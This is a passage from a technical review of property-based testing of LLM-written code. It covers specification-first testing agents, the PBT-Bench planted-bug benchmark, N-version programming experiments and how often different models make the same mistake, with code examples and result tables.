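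It is less certain that the agents differ so much in which individual bugs they find. The six runs together found 270 distinct bugs, and each run found fewer than half of them. Two runs of the same agent would therefore also have found partly different bugs. Shukla and colleagues do not report how much the bugs differ between such runs, so some of the 99 bugs that only one agent found may reflect luck more than method.

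### A follow request that stays pending

The application that imitates Instagram has public and private accounts. According to its requirements document, following a public account takes effect immediately, while following a private one creates a request for the owner to approve or decline. The specification-first agent reasoned that the rule for public accounts should hold whatever had happened between the two people before. In simplified form, with some names changed, its test looks like this:

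```python
HISTORIES = [
    "strangers",
    "follows",
    "stopped following",
    "asked while private, owner said no",
    "asked while private, no answer yet",
    "blocked, later unblocked",
]

@given(history=st.sampled_from(HISTORIES))
def test_public_follow_is_immediate(history):
    owner = make_user("public")
    viewer = make_user("public")
    set_up_history(viewer, owner, history)
    response = viewer.follow(owner)
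    assert response.json()["status"] == "accepted"
```

Five of the six histories worked. In the other, the viewer asks to follow a private account, the owner makes the account public, and the viewer tries again. The application still answers "pending", and the owner's posts never reach the viewer's feed unless the viewer thinks of cancelling the old request first. The cause is two lines in the function that handles follows:

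```python
if existing:
    return {"status": existing["status"]}
```

Here `existing` is any earlier follow or request between the two accounts. The function repeats its status without checking whether the account is still private. This looks like a sensible way to handle a repeated request unless the reader compares it with the document. Random sampling contributed little, since the generator chooses among only six values. An ordinary test with six cases would have worked as well if someone had thought to vary the history.

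The specification-first agent also found a serious bug in the application that imitates GitHub. The requirements document says that a commit, a saved set of changes, moves its branch forward and that history is append-only. The agent had between two and five users commit to one branch at the same time. Even with two users, the application reported success to both but kept only one commit. This contradicts Zietsman's view of race conditions, because the rule was in the requirements before any code existed.

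The baseline also wrote tests for simultaneous actions, but only where the code documents a guarantee, as it does for assigning issue numbers. The commit function has no docstring and no lock to keep two users from changing the branch at once. But three related functions do lock the branch, and the specification-first agent cited them in its report as evidence that the missing lock was an oversight.

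### A username stored under a different name

One of the applications, for organising events, uses Django, a Python framework for websites. When someone registers, a form checks that the username, exactly as typed, is free. The code then stores a normalised version, in which some special characters become ordinary letters. A person who registers as `ª`, the small raised letter in some Spanish abbreviations, gets an account called `a`. The site logs the new member in straight away, but their next login fails because the site looks for an account called `ª`. If another member is already called `a`, the form still accepts `ª` and the registration ends in a server error.

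Only the baseline found this bug. It had read both the form and the code that stores the account, and it tested whether they agreed. The requirements document doesn't mention normalisation, and few such documents would.

Still, a tester with only the document could have written this property, since anyone would expect to log in with the name they registered. The code was probably more useful for choosing the inputs, because a generator that drew only ordinary letters would never have exposed the fault.

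In the application that imitates Amazon, the baseline agent used the code for one field to judge the code for a neighbouring one. A seller who enters a malformed stock count gets a proper error message, but leaving the price blank causes a server error. The agent took the error message as evidence of how the application should handle a blank price, so it didn't need a requirements document.

### The same permission written twice

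Comparing two parts of the code shows that they disagree but not which is right. In the application that imitates Discord, a chat service, some members have permission to kick others out of a group. The document exempts anyone whose highest role outranks the kicker's. Someone of equal rank does not outrank the kicker, so the kick should go ahead.

The code contains this rule twice. One copy decides whether to carry out the kick, and the other decides whether to show the button for it:

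| Rank of the person to be kicked | Document | Kick request | Kick button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | Allowed | Succeeds | Shown |
| Equal | Allowed | Succeeds | Hidden |
| Higher | Forbidden | Refused | Hidden |

Both agents found the disagreement, and both tests failed when two members had equal rank. The baseline's test required only that the two copies of the rule agree. The baseline's suggested patch changed the kick request to match the button, although the kick request had the correct rule. With that patch, the test would have passed even though both places had the wrong rule.

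The specification-first agent compared the kick request with the document and found the request correct. It then compared the button with the kick request and suggested changing a `<` to `<=` in the button's code.

Shukla and colleagues think the baseline treated whichever copy it read first as the reference. They present this as an anecdote, and one case cannot show how often such patches go wrong. Haeri and Ghelichi describe a related danger, that systems that repair code and tests together can rewrite a correct test to match faulty code.

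### The builder had the same document

Here the builder and the tester worked from the same requirements document, so the tester's success cannot come from extra information about what users wanted. In Haeri and Ghelichi's main experiment, by contrast, the tester had rules that the coding model had never seen.

Claude Opus 5 both built and tested ten of the applications. The specification-first agent found 57 bugs in these, or 5.7 per application, compared with 4.6 in those the older model built. The harder requirements may explain the increase, but Claude Opus 5 can evidently find many of its own mistakes when it rereads the specification with a different task.

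The worked examples look more like oversights than misreadings. The rule about public accounts is clear, and the builder probably just forgot about old requests. The reviewer saw only failing tests, so if the model misread a sentence the same way both times, the error could not have been counted. The experiment therefore shows that a second reading catches mistakes, but not how many misreadings it misses.

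Omitted requirements may also be under-represented among the 169 bugs. The researchers had a model sort the bugs into fifteen detailed classes, and none of the classes is simply for missing features. This may be because the agent studies the existing code before deciding what to test, and because its prompt steers it towards interactions between features that already work. Testing each requirement should be a better way to find missing features. *From Runnable to Shippable* (2026) describes such a system, TDDev, which derives acceptance tests from the requirements and runs them by simulating a user in a browser.

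### How reliable the bug counts are

Claude Opus 5 wrote all the tests and judged them. It linked 193 of the specification-first agent's 204 failing tests to a bug, and 186 of the baseline's 193. These high rates could mean that both agents discarded their bad tests before the review, or that the reviewer tends to agree with the testers. The reviewer may also have been able to tell which agent wrote a test, even without labels. The name of the kick test, for example, contains "prd", the usual abbreviation for a product requirements document.

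Two of the researchers checked 25 of the candidate bugs by hand, without knowing which agent had found them. They judged all 25 to be genuine defects, though they were unsure whether four mattered in practice. If the 25 had been a simple random sample, this result would still be compatible with 19 of the 169 candidates (about 11%) being false. So most of the bugs are probably real, but the check is too small to support a comparison as close as 126 against 113.

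The overlap also depends on whether the reviewer noticed when two tests exposed the same fault. If it didn't, it would have counted the fault twice and made the agents look more different than they were.

*Framework and Benchmark for Code-Driven Agentic Testing in Web Development* (2026) presents CATTest, a collection of AI-built web applications with annotated bugs. The paper's automated judge found many bugs that human testers had missed.

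The quality of the documents also matters. The ViBench team, which included one of Shukla's co-authors, wrote them for a benchmark, and they are thorough. Shukla and colleagues expect their method to do worse with a thin or outdated specification, which many real projects have.

### Properties from the document or the code alone

In the main comparison, one agent had the specification and the code, while the other had only the code. Their prompts also differed, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the specification. The specification-first prompt tells the agent to look especially for sequences of operations and interactions between features, which probably accounts for some of the state and lifecycle bugs that agent found.

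Shukla and colleagues also ran a stricter comparison on the same 25 applications, with prompts matched as closely as possible. One agent wrote its properties from the document before opening the code, while the other wrote them from the code and never saw the document. Both then used the code to write and run the tests, but neither could change the meaning of its properties. A record of the agents' actions confirmed that none of those working from the document had opened the code early.

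| | Properties from the document | Properties from the code |
|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 704 | 502 |
| Tests that exposed a candidate bug | 14.2% | 31.5% |
| Candidate bugs | 78 | 117 |
| Candidate bugs that only this agent found | 41 | 80 |

The code-only agent found 1.5 times as many bugs as its counterpart, and about twice as many per test. In the main comparison, the specification-first agent found 2.7 times as many bugs per test as the baseline. Its use of the specification is therefore unlikely to explain that higher rate. A more likely cause is its prompt, which asked for a few tests of bug-prone behaviour, perhaps together with the freedom to add properties after reading the code.

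The result led the researchers to design the specification-first agent, which combines both sources. They then tested it on the same 25 applications, which may have favoured it over a baseline adapted from earlier work. They did not fully compare it with an agent that received both the document and the code but could read them in any order, so the evidence that reading the document first helps comes from the spot checks. On PBT-Bench, where both agents had the same library documentation, the agents found 88% and 85% of the planted bugs.

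These results suggest that code-derived tests have some value. In the experiments on single functions, a tester that relied on faulty code often had nothing else to compare it with. In an application, a fault in one place may contradict a docstring, a neighbouring check or a second copy of the same rule, or it may cause a crash. Newly built applications seem to have many bugs of this sort, and requirements documents rarely discuss them.

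But in the stricter comparison, the code-only agent missed 41 of the 158 bugs (about a quarter), all of which the other agent found from the document. If the code applies a rule wrongly everywhere, a test derived from the code can't reveal the error, because the code has no correct version to compare against. As the kick permission example shows, an agent without the document can also report a real bug but suggest the wrong fix, so someone should check its patches against the requirements before accepting them.

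## Benchmarks of planted bugs

The two agents that tested ViBench's applications found 169 candidate bugs between them, but nobody knows how many they both missed. Jing and colleagues point out that a bug hunt in ordinary software can only measure what share of the reported bugs are real. When researchers plant the bugs themselves, they know how many there are and can calculate a detection rate. They also know which inputs trigger each bug, so they can work out why a test missed it.

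Mutation testing plants bugs automatically. A tool makes many mutants of a program, for instance by changing `<=` to `<`, and counts those that make at least one test fail. Some of these changes have no effect on behaviour, so no test could catch them. *Etna* avoids this problem by using hand-made mutants that each violate a stated property. It uses mutants rather than code coverage as a measure because tests that cover more code do not always find more bugs.

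### Fifty times as many mutants per test

*An Empirical Evaluation of Property-Based Testing in Python* (Ravi and Coblenz, 2025) applied mutation testing to the existing test suites of 40 projects that use Hypothesis. The average property-based test found about 50 times as many mutants as the average unit test.

That ratio is per test, and the unit tests found far more mutants in total. Canedo reports that of the 1,610 mutants detected by the suites in the same study, unit tests found 1,365 and property-based tests found 467. By subtraction, only property-based tests found the other 245. The per-test ratio and the totals are consistent only if the projects had many more unit tests than property-based tests, perhaps 150 times as many.

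According to Shukla and colleagues, the 50-fold ratio holds even after controlling for coverage, so running more of the program doesn't fully explain the advantage of property-based tests. But the ratio counts a property-based test as one test even though it runs many inputs. Developers also choose which functions to test with properties, and they may pick those where properties work best. Rewriting an ordinary unit test as a property therefore would not necessarily make it 50 times as effective.

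Running many inputs explains little of the advantage. Ravi and Coblenz found that 76% of the mutants that property-based tests caught were caught within the first 20 inputs. They also found that simple tests, which looked for exceptions, checked types or checked that a collection contained an item, were over 19 times as effective as other property-based tests. Such tests easily catch a program that crashes or returns the wrong type of value. Small random changes to a program often cause these failures, but misread requirements usually don't.

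### A property that moves with the fault

Canedo's own results are less favourable to property-based testing. On 366 mutants of an air traffic control simulator, 12 suites of property-based tests caught only three that the hand-written tests missed, while the hand-written tests caught 64 that the property-based tests missed.

This is partly because some of the properties were circular. An aircraft in a holding pattern flies a racetrack-shaped loop whose width is twice its turn radius, and the radius grows with the square of the speed. One mutant changed a speed from 230 to 200 knots, which shrank the loop to (200/230)² ≈ 76% of its proper width. The test allowed an error of only 6%, but it passed because it calculated the expected width with the simulator's own turn-radius function, at the same wrong speed. The expected and actual widths shrank together, so testing more inputs would not have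 exposed the bug.

Mutation testing can expose this kind of circularity, but not the kind that comes from a shared misreading, because it treats the original program as correct. If the program and the property are based on the same misreading of the request, the property can still catch nearly every mutant. Properties that a tool derives from the code can also score well. In one comparison in *Generating Property-Based Regression Tests from Source Code Semantics* (2026), EvoSuite-PBT reached a mutation score of 63.8%, 8.6 percentage points above EvoSuite, an established test generator for Java. A high mutation score means that a test constrains the program tightly, but the program may still not do what the user wanted.

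### The first model-written properties

In *Can Large Language Models Write Good Property-Based Tests?*, Vikram, Sunshine and colleagues (2023) had three models write property-based tests from the documentation of 40 Python library functions. Each test had to run without errors of its own, then accept the real function, and finally reject *property mutants*, which are altered versions of the function that break a documented property. NumPy's cumulative sum, for example, is documented to return a result of the same size as the input, so a suitable mutant would return one of a different size.

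GPT-4, the best model, took 2.4 attempts on average with the better of two prompts to produce a test that ran and accepted the real function. But it wrote correct tests for only 21% of the documented properties. Some tests failed before they checked anything. One, for Python's `timedelta` type, set no upper limit on the number of days, so it could generate values too large for the type to store.

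A later comparison suggests that model-written properties and examples miss different bugs. *Understanding the Characteristics of LLM-Generated Property-Based Tests in Exploring Edge Cases* (Tanaka, Tanaka and colleagues, 2025) used 16 of HumanEval's standard solutions that fail a larger set of tests. These bugs were accidental, but the researchers knew about them in advance. Claude Sonnet 4's property-based tests caught 11 of the 16, as did its example-based tests, and together they caught 13. The researchers had first discarded every test with a wrong property or expected value, which a user without the correct answers could not do. Sixteen programs are also too few to rank the two methods.

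### How PBT-Bench works

PBT-Bench, which Jing and colleagues built, tests coding agents on a larger scale, with 365 planted bugs across 100 problems based on 40 real Python libraries. A language model proposed the bugs and the researchers reviewed them. For each problem, the agent receives the faulty library, its documentation and existing tests, all of which pass. It must write tests that expose the bugs, using the documentation as its only oracle. The agent can access the code, but the main prompt tells it not to read it while working out what the library should do.

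The researchers made the bugs hard to spot. Each is at least two function calls below the public interface, and different inputs trigger different bugs. They also ran two models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GLM 5.1, on every candidate problem and dropped or redesigned any problem where both models found every bug. The detection rates are therefore lower than they would be on an unfiltered set of similar bugs.

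There are three levels of difficulty:

- **Level 1 (87 bugs)** needs at most one special condition on the input. A function that went wrong only on an empty list would fit here.
- **Level 2 (184 bugs)** needs several conditions at once. One example is in bidict, a library for dictionaries that work in both directions. When a program updates a non-empty dictionary with another two-way dictionary, the new entries replace the old ones instead of joining them.
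- **Level 3 (94 bugs)** involves several operations or a comparison between runs. One is in tomlkit, which reads and writes configuration files in the TOML format. If a file splits one table into three or more sections with other tables in between, reading the file and writing it back produces duplicate table definitions.

A short test can expose the bidict bug:

```python
from bidict import bidict
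from hypothesis import given, strategies as st

@given(st.sets(st.integers(0, 99)), st.sets(st.integers(100, 199)))
def test_update_keeps_old_entries(old, new):
    d = bidict({n: n for n in old})
    d.update(bidict({n: n for n in new}))
    assert set(d) == old | new
```

The two sets cannot overlap, so the updated dictionary should contain every key from both. Most random inputs reveal the bug once a test makes this call, but agents rarely thought to pass one two-way dictionary to another. The tomlkit bug is hard for the opposite reason. Testing that a file survives being read and written back is an obvious idea, but a generator will almost never produce a file with this shape by accident:

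```toml
[fruit.apple]
[animal]
[fruit.pear]
[mineral]
[fruit.plum]
```

The original experiment ran eight models three times with each of two prompts. These two bugs were the only ones that no model found more than once with the same prompt.

### How the benchmark gives credit

PBT-Bench runs each test on the library with all of a problem's bugs in place, then repairs one bug and runs the test again:

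| All bugs present | One bug repaired | Credit for that bug |
|---|---|---|
| Fails | Passes | Yes |
| Fails | Fails | No |
| Passes | Passes | No |

This rule excludes tests that fail on everything, and it needs no human or model to judge the result. But a test that fails because of two bugs at once gets credit for neither, since it still fails when only one of them is repaired. The benchmark's versions of bidict and transitions (a library for state machines) also each have an unplanted bug that violates the library's own documentation. A test that detects only that bug gets no credit, because it fails both before and after the planted bug is repaired.

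The rule also gives credit to some unsound tests. Suppose the documentation specifies a list of matches in any order, the real library happens to sort them, and a planted bug drops one. A test that checks for the exact sorted list would fail on the faulty library and pass on the repaired one. It would get full credit, although it would also fail on a correct library that used another order. SpecGuardBench checks for this with alternative correct programs, but PBT-Bench has only one correct version of each library. An agent can also raise any number of false alarms without lowering its main score, which counts only the bugs it found.

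### What the models found

Jing and colleagues compared two prompts. The open-ended prompt asked for a test that fails on the current library and would pass once someone had fixed it. The property prompt required Hypothesis, asked for tests of everything in the documentation and listed useful kinds of property. They later added Claude Opus 4.8 to the original eight models. The table gives the average share of a problem's bugs that each model found:

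| Model | Open-ended prompt | Property prompt | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 76.7% | 83.4% | +6.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.3% | 81.2% | +41.9 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 53.5% | 78.0% | +24.5 |
| GLM 5.1 | 66.6% | 72.1% | +5.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.2% | 62.8% | +6.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 64.2% | 61.0% | −3.2 |
| Step 3.5 Flash | 37.8% | 58.1% | +20.3 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 31.4% | 54.3% | +22.9 |
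| Grok 4.1 Fast | 50.1% | 42.1% | −8.0 |

Opus 4.8's low score with the open-ended prompt comes mostly from stopping early. It typically wrote two tests per problem and found at least one bug in 97% of problems, but all the bugs in only 12%. However, the model had been asked for "a test". The start of the prompt included a note that there might be more than one issue, but the instruction to cover as many as possible appeared only in the closing notes. With the property prompt, Opus 4.8 wrote about 22 tests per problem.

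The last column therefore does not measure the value of properties over examples. To test parts of the prompt separately, Jing and colleagues wrote a third version that kept the instructions to use Hypothesis and cover the documentation but left out the list of property types and the step-by-step template. Opus 4.8 found 80.8% of the bugs with it, almost as many as with the full prompt. Qwen 3.6 Plus found 71.3%, so the list and template seem to have helped it a little. Because the third prompt kept both instructions, neither result can separate the effect of using Hypothesis from the effect of being told to cover the documentation, though the instruction to cover the documentation seems more important for Opus 4.8.

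Paraphrasing the property prompt also changed how many bugs Sonnet 4.6 found, from 76.2% with one version to 84.2% with another. Small differences between models in the table could easily come from how well the prompt suits each model.

### Why the tests missed bugs

Jing and colleagues used fixed rules to classify 320 failures, half from each prompt. With the open-ended prompt, 59% of the failures involved a wrong expected result and 32% involved examples that did not trigger the bug. With the property prompt, wrong expected results fell to 21%, and most failures came from the generator.

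In 31% of the property-prompt failures, the test discarded the inputs that would have exposed the bug. Hypothesis's `assume` function skips any input that does not meet a condition. One bug appeared only when two values were equal, but Sonnet 4.6's test began with `assume(val1 != val2)`, which reduced *p* in the earlier sampling formula to zero. Another 31% of failures came from generators with an unsuitable range. DeepSeek V3.2's test, for instance, drew a cache's expiry time from all integers, so it had almost no chance of hitting the few seconds around the boundary where the bug appeared.

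Even with the documentation, the agents sometimes wrote circular tests that used the library as its own oracle, usually by writing data out and reading it back with the same faulty code. Jing and colleagues treat these tests as a category of failure, which made up about 14% of the property-prompt failures, averaged over the eight models.

The same model also found different bugs with different prompts. With the property prompt, Sonnet 4.6 found 317 of the 365 bugs in at least two of its three runs. Adding the bugs it reliably found with the open-ended prompt raised the total to 347, and adding every other model and prompt raised it to 363. More attempts alone would raise the total, but a team with a single model could evidently find a good many more bugs by asking it to test in two ways.

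### Claude Opus 5 and the bugs that both agents missed

Shukla and colleagues later ran their specification-first agent and the code-derived baseline on PBT-Bench, both with Claude Opus 5. This time the baseline had the documentation too:

| | Specification-first agent | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 2,314 | 3,135 |
| Tests that earned credit for a bug | 36% | 25% |
| Bugs found, out of 365 | 321 (88%) | 309 (85%) |
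| Bugs that only this agent found | 33 | 21 |

The difference between 33 and 21 could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.13 on a simple sign test). Both agents found 84% of the bugs that either found, compared with 41% on the ViBench applications. Shukla and colleagues suggest that the overlap was higher here because library documentation, unlike a requirements document, describes what individual functions do, much as the code does.

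These scores are not directly comparable with the earlier ones. Shukla and colleagues noticed that the documentation supplied with PBT-Bench sometimes reveals the properties to test, or even the bugs, so they generated new documentation from the libraries' websites. The older scores may therefore be somewhat too high. But Shukla and colleagues' agents had internet access and could in principle have looked up the original library. Jing and colleagues had blocked this in their run of Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, which found 78.6% of the bugs.

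Because the bugs were planted, we also know that there were 365 in total and that both agents missed the same 23. The specification-first agent found 288 of the 309 bugs that the baseline found, or 93%. If the two agents' misses were unrelated, it should also have found about 93% of all the bugs, which would put the total near 344 and leave only two that both had missed. They missed far more than two in common, so the agents, which used the same model, tended to miss the same bugs. The same calculation for ViBench gives about 203 bugs, which is probably too low for the same reason. Six runs on those applications eventually found 270 candidates.

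### How realistic the planted bugs are

Jing and colleagues accepted only bugs that a property could expose. Each bug had to violate a documented rule and appear reliably on certain inputs, without involving files, networks or clocks. A generator based on the documentation alone also had to be able to find it. These criteria are reasonable for a benchmark of property-based testing, but because of them a score of 88% does not measure the share of *all* bugs that such tests would find. The researchers also chose well-documented libraries, and many projects have much worse documentation.

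The researchers matched four of the planted bugs to real defects that the libraries' developers had fixed. The tomlkit bug alters the line that fixed an earlier defect, so the example from the original bug report fails again.

The libraries are mature and written by people, and a model may know from its training how they should behave. It has no such knowledge of an application that an agent built last week. Bugs in that application also arise differently from planted bugs, which make a correct library depart from clear documentation. In the benchmark, the agent that writes the tests did not write the library. PBT-Bench can therefore measure how well a model turns a documented rule into a test, but not how often a model that misreads a requirement when writing code will repeat the mistake in its tests.

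## Having a second model write the properties

Having a different model write the properties is an obvious precaution in case the first model misreads the request when it writes the code. But both models work from the same request, so they may misread it in the same way. How much the precaution helps depends on how often different authors make the same mistake, a question software engineers debated long before language models could program.

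### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

The argument was about N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately, every version runs on each input, and the system uses the majority's answer. If each version fails on one input in a thousand and the failures are independent, any two versions fail together on only one input in a million. Some engineers proposed using the same reasoning for testing, by running two versions on many inputs and treating matching answers as correct, so that nobody had to work out the right answers.

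In 1986, Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* tested the assumption that programs written separately fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a Pascal program for a hypothetical anti-missile system, which reads simulated radar points and decides whether to launch an interceptor. They worked from the same specification, which the researchers had revised after an earlier experiment exposed ambiguities, and were told not to discuss the project. After each program had passed its own set of 200 random tests, the researchers ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference implementation.

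Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 126 expected if failures were independent. On two inputs, eight programs failed. Each of the shared faults that the researchers examined appeared in programs from both universities, so shared teaching doesn't explain them.

One condition required the programs to decide whether three points lie on a straight line. A program can do this by checking whether the angle at one of the points is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. One of their programs failed 231 times as a result, and another failed 37 times, always on inputs where the first also failed. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification for any of the common faults. The programmers apparently understood what the program should do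 but got the geometry wrong.

Proponents of N-version programming disputed the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of misdescribing it. The experiment had concluded only that, for this application, an N-version system may be less reliable than the theory of independent failures predicts. That theory treats every input as equally difficult. If some inputs are harder than others, programs can fail together even when their programmers share no misconception. Knight and Leveson pointed out that the reason for a joint failure doesn't matter for a system in use. It can matter for testing, because a property may be easy to check on an input whose exact answer is hard to compute.

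### The same specification with coding agents

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the same specification to agents built on 23 models, and each agent wrote one program in each of Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200-test screen, and 27 of those programs never failed on a million further inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

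Most of the joint failures came from one mistake. Two of the conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius, and many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points. For a long, flat triangle, this circle is larger than necessary. The points (0, 0), (4, 0) and (2, 1) fit inside a circle of radius 2, but the circle through all three has a radius of 2.5. If the given radius is 2.2, the points fit, but these programs report that they don't.

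The mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs from several companies' agents. Of the 210 pairs in which both programs failed at least once, 121 failed on exactly the same inputs. None of the eleven admitted programs from OpenAI's Codex failed.

Ron and colleagues nevertheless recommend combining programs, because a majority vote among three reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Much of that improvement comes from outvoting one program that accounted for 10,469 of the roughly 18,600 failures. Without that program, the average for a single program would have been about 173. A vote also cannot correct the circle mistake when two of the three programs contain it.

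### How often different models make the same mistake

A broader measurement comes from Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. They had twelve models solve 224 programming-contest problems in five languages, discarded programs that failed three basic tests, and compared the remaining faulty programs in pairs. If two programs fail *F*₁ and *F*₂ of *T* tests, and the failures fall on the tests at random, the expected number of joint failures is

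F₁F₂ / T

If two programs fail independently and each fails four of ten tests, they should have an average of 1.6 failures in common. On average across the problems, 65.9% of the pairs had significantly more shared failures than expected by chance. On boundary cases, such as the largest permitted input, the figure was 71.8%.

The researchers then simulated majority votes and calculated how much of the improvement expected under independence the votes actually delivered:

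| Programs in the vote | All from one model | From at least two models |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 27% | 44% |
| Five | 24% | 44% |

Using a different model helps, but gives less than half the benefit that independence would. Changing the programming language helped less, and changing the prompt hardly helped at all, even when the new prompt asked for an unconventional solution. The least correlated pair of models, GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, achieved 59% of the benefit of independence with three programs. But no combination was more reliable than the best single model.

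These figures don't directly measure how often a property would repeat a program's mistake. Some joint failures occurred because programs were too slow or ran out of memory on large inputs, and a model writing properties has no reason to reproduce such a fault. But contest problems are unusually precise, so ordinary requests probably lead to more shared misreadings. Nogueira and colleagues also left out the largest frontier models, and the stronger models they tested had less in common with the others.

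Counting joint failures can also miss a shared mistake. The researchers read roughly 650 faulty programs and found that programs that failed on different inputs often had the same underlying problem. In one task about the layout of values on a grid, 34 faulty programs failed in 16 different patterns, mostly because they relied on overall quantities such as the grid's dimensions instead of the layout. Two authors can therefore reason in the same wrong way and still expose each other's errors on some inputs.

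A different model may also have learned a rule that the coding model did not. Zietsman asked four AI review tools to find bugs that violated professional rules, without giving them the rules. One function swapped the fuel reserves required for jet and piston aircraft. Gemini caught this in all five runs, but the other three tools never did, and Claude confidently described the swapped values as the real rule. Another function broke a medical-coding rule that the external cause of an injury cannot be the principal diagnosis, and all four tools missed it in every run. In this experiment, changing the model helped only when the new one had learned the rule. The experiment was small, used bugs chosen to be obscure, and tested reviewers rather than property writers.

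### Model-written properties on programs that pass their tests

*Can LLMs Test Their Own Code?* (Holloway, Wang and colleagues, ICML 2026) checks programs against properties instead of against other programs. Its method, X-PBT, runs model-written property-based tests on programs that have already passed a benchmark's unit tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4 and GPT-5.1 wrote the programs for HumanEval and MBPP+, another collection of short Python tasks.

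Between 2.8% and 15.3% of these programs failed a property. On MBPP+, 3.6% to 7.4% failed one even though they had also passed the benchmark's hidden tests. The researchers checked the failures by hand and found that 26% exposed faults in the benchmarks' own reference solutions. An example-based test that takes its expected output from a faulty reference would pass a program that repeats the fault, so a property from another source is valuable. Some of the remaining failures may not be program faults either, because a model can write a property that is too strict, as happened with the Roman numerals.

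Holloway and colleagues also varied which model wrote the properties. The failure rates did not depend on models being lenient towards their own programs, which seems to suggest that a model can test its own code about as well as another model can. This may be because models seldom repeat their coding mistakes when they write properties, or because different models misread the same tasks in the same way. In the second case, changing the writer doesn't help, and the failure rates can't reveal the problem, because a misreading shared by every model produces no failures with any combination of models. If the property writers could see the programs, faulty code may also have influenced all of them.

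Properties can also be incomplete. *From Prompts to Properties* (2025), an earlier study of the older models StarCoder and CodeLlama, found that its properties lacked 9% to 13% of the tasks' constraints. A program can violate any of the missing constraints and still pass the property tests.

### Returning failures for repair

He, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *Use Property-Based Testing to Bridge LLM Code Generation and Validation*, use properties to repair programs as well as to test them. Their system, Property-Generated Solver (PGS), divides the work between a coder and a tester. The same model can play both roles. A later version of the paper gives the following procedure:

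1. The coder writes a program from the problem description.
2. The tester proposes five properties, turns them into executable checks and writes a script that generates 64 inputs.
3. The tester discards checks that reject the correct answers to the problem's public examples. It also tries to discard checks that accept outputs already known to be wrong.
4. The system inserts the remaining checks into the program as assertions and runs it.
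5. If a check fails, the tester picks the shortest failing input and returns it with the program's output and the violated property.
6. The coder revises the program, up to five times.

The case for having a second model write properties is that a property is often easier to get right than an exact output. For example, a program that lists a number's prime factors, including repeats, should return `[2, 2, 3]` for 12. A model that forgets the repeats might write a program that returns `[2, 3]` and a test that expects it. But if the model also writes the property that the factors must multiply to the original number, the program fails, because 2 × 3 is 6. The model can write that property without factorizing anything. It does need to write enough properties to rule out other wrong answers, such as `[3, 4]`, which is in order and multiplies to 12 even though 4 is not prime.

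The circle mistake is another case where a property can avoid the difficult calculation. A tester can start with a circle, pick three points inside it, and require the program to accept them:

```python
import math
from hypothesis import given, strategies as st

def to_point(polar):
    distance, angle = polar
    return distance * math.cos(angle), distance * math.sin(angle)

points = st.tuples(
    st.floats(0, 2), st.floats(0, 2 * math.pi)
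).map(to_point)

@given(points, points, points)
def test_points_from_a_circle_fit(a, b, c):
    assert fits_in_circle([a, b, c], radius=2.01)
```

Every point is at most 2 from the centre, so the three must fit, and the extra 0.01 allows for rounding. The faulty programs would reject many of these triples. This test could expose the mistake even if its author would have made it too when writing the program. If the author instead calculated the expected answer from the circle through the three points, the test would repeat the mistake, whichever model wrote it. A function that always returned `True` would pass this test, so it needs a companion test with points that cannot fit.

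On LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems, PGS produced more correct programs than three rival methods that use generated tests or feedback from running the code:

| Model | Without these methods | Best of three rivals | PGS |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 26.7% | 31.3% | 34.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 31.8% | 38.5% | 40.0% |
| Qwen3-30B | 52.2% | 61.5% | 65.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 63.1% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
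| DeepSeek-R1 (32B) | 64.4% | 73.6% | 76.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 72.5% | 80.5% | 83.2% |

PGS improved on the unrepaired programs by 7 to 13 points, but on the best rival by only 1.5 to 3.6. When He and colleagues added the parts of the system one at a time for DeepSeek-R1, returning the shortest failing input added 2.8 points, the properties 1.3, the filter for bad checks 3.1, and repeated rounds of repair 4.9. The filter thus added more than the unfiltered properties did, but it depends on example answers that came with the problems, so part of the standard of correctness came from outside the models.

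The filter helped most on hard problems. In the first section's comparison of checking and coding, DeepSeek-R1 wrote valid checks for 76.5% of the hard problems but solved only 32.4% of them. Filtering raised the share of valid checks to 88.2%. On easy problems, checking was only slightly easier than coding, with valid checks for 93.8% of problems and correct solutions for 90.6%.

He and colleagues also changed the tester while DeepSeek-R1 still wrote the code. PGS solved 76.5% of the LiveCodeBench problems with DeepSeek-R1 in both roles, 76.1% with Qwen3 as the tester and 74.9% with Qwen2.5. They argue that properties break the "cycle of self-deception", since even a weaker model from another family can provide useful feedback. But if shared mistakes had been a large obstacle, a sufficiently different tester should have raised the score, and neither Qwen model did. As with X-PBT, there may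 have been few shared mistakes, or all the models may have shared them. Using a more independent tester may also have raised the score a little while its weaker abilities lowered it.

The models were more alike than their names suggest, because DeepSeek built this version of R1 on Qwen2.5. The tester also may not have been independent of the code, since the published prompt for writing the checks in the 2025 version contains the candidate program as well as the problem. Konstantinou and colleagues found that this kind of exposure to the code reduced fault detection, so hiding the program may help more than changing the model. Better information can also help. Haeri and Ghelichi found that their written rules improved results even when a single model filled every role.

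### Estimating error from disagreement

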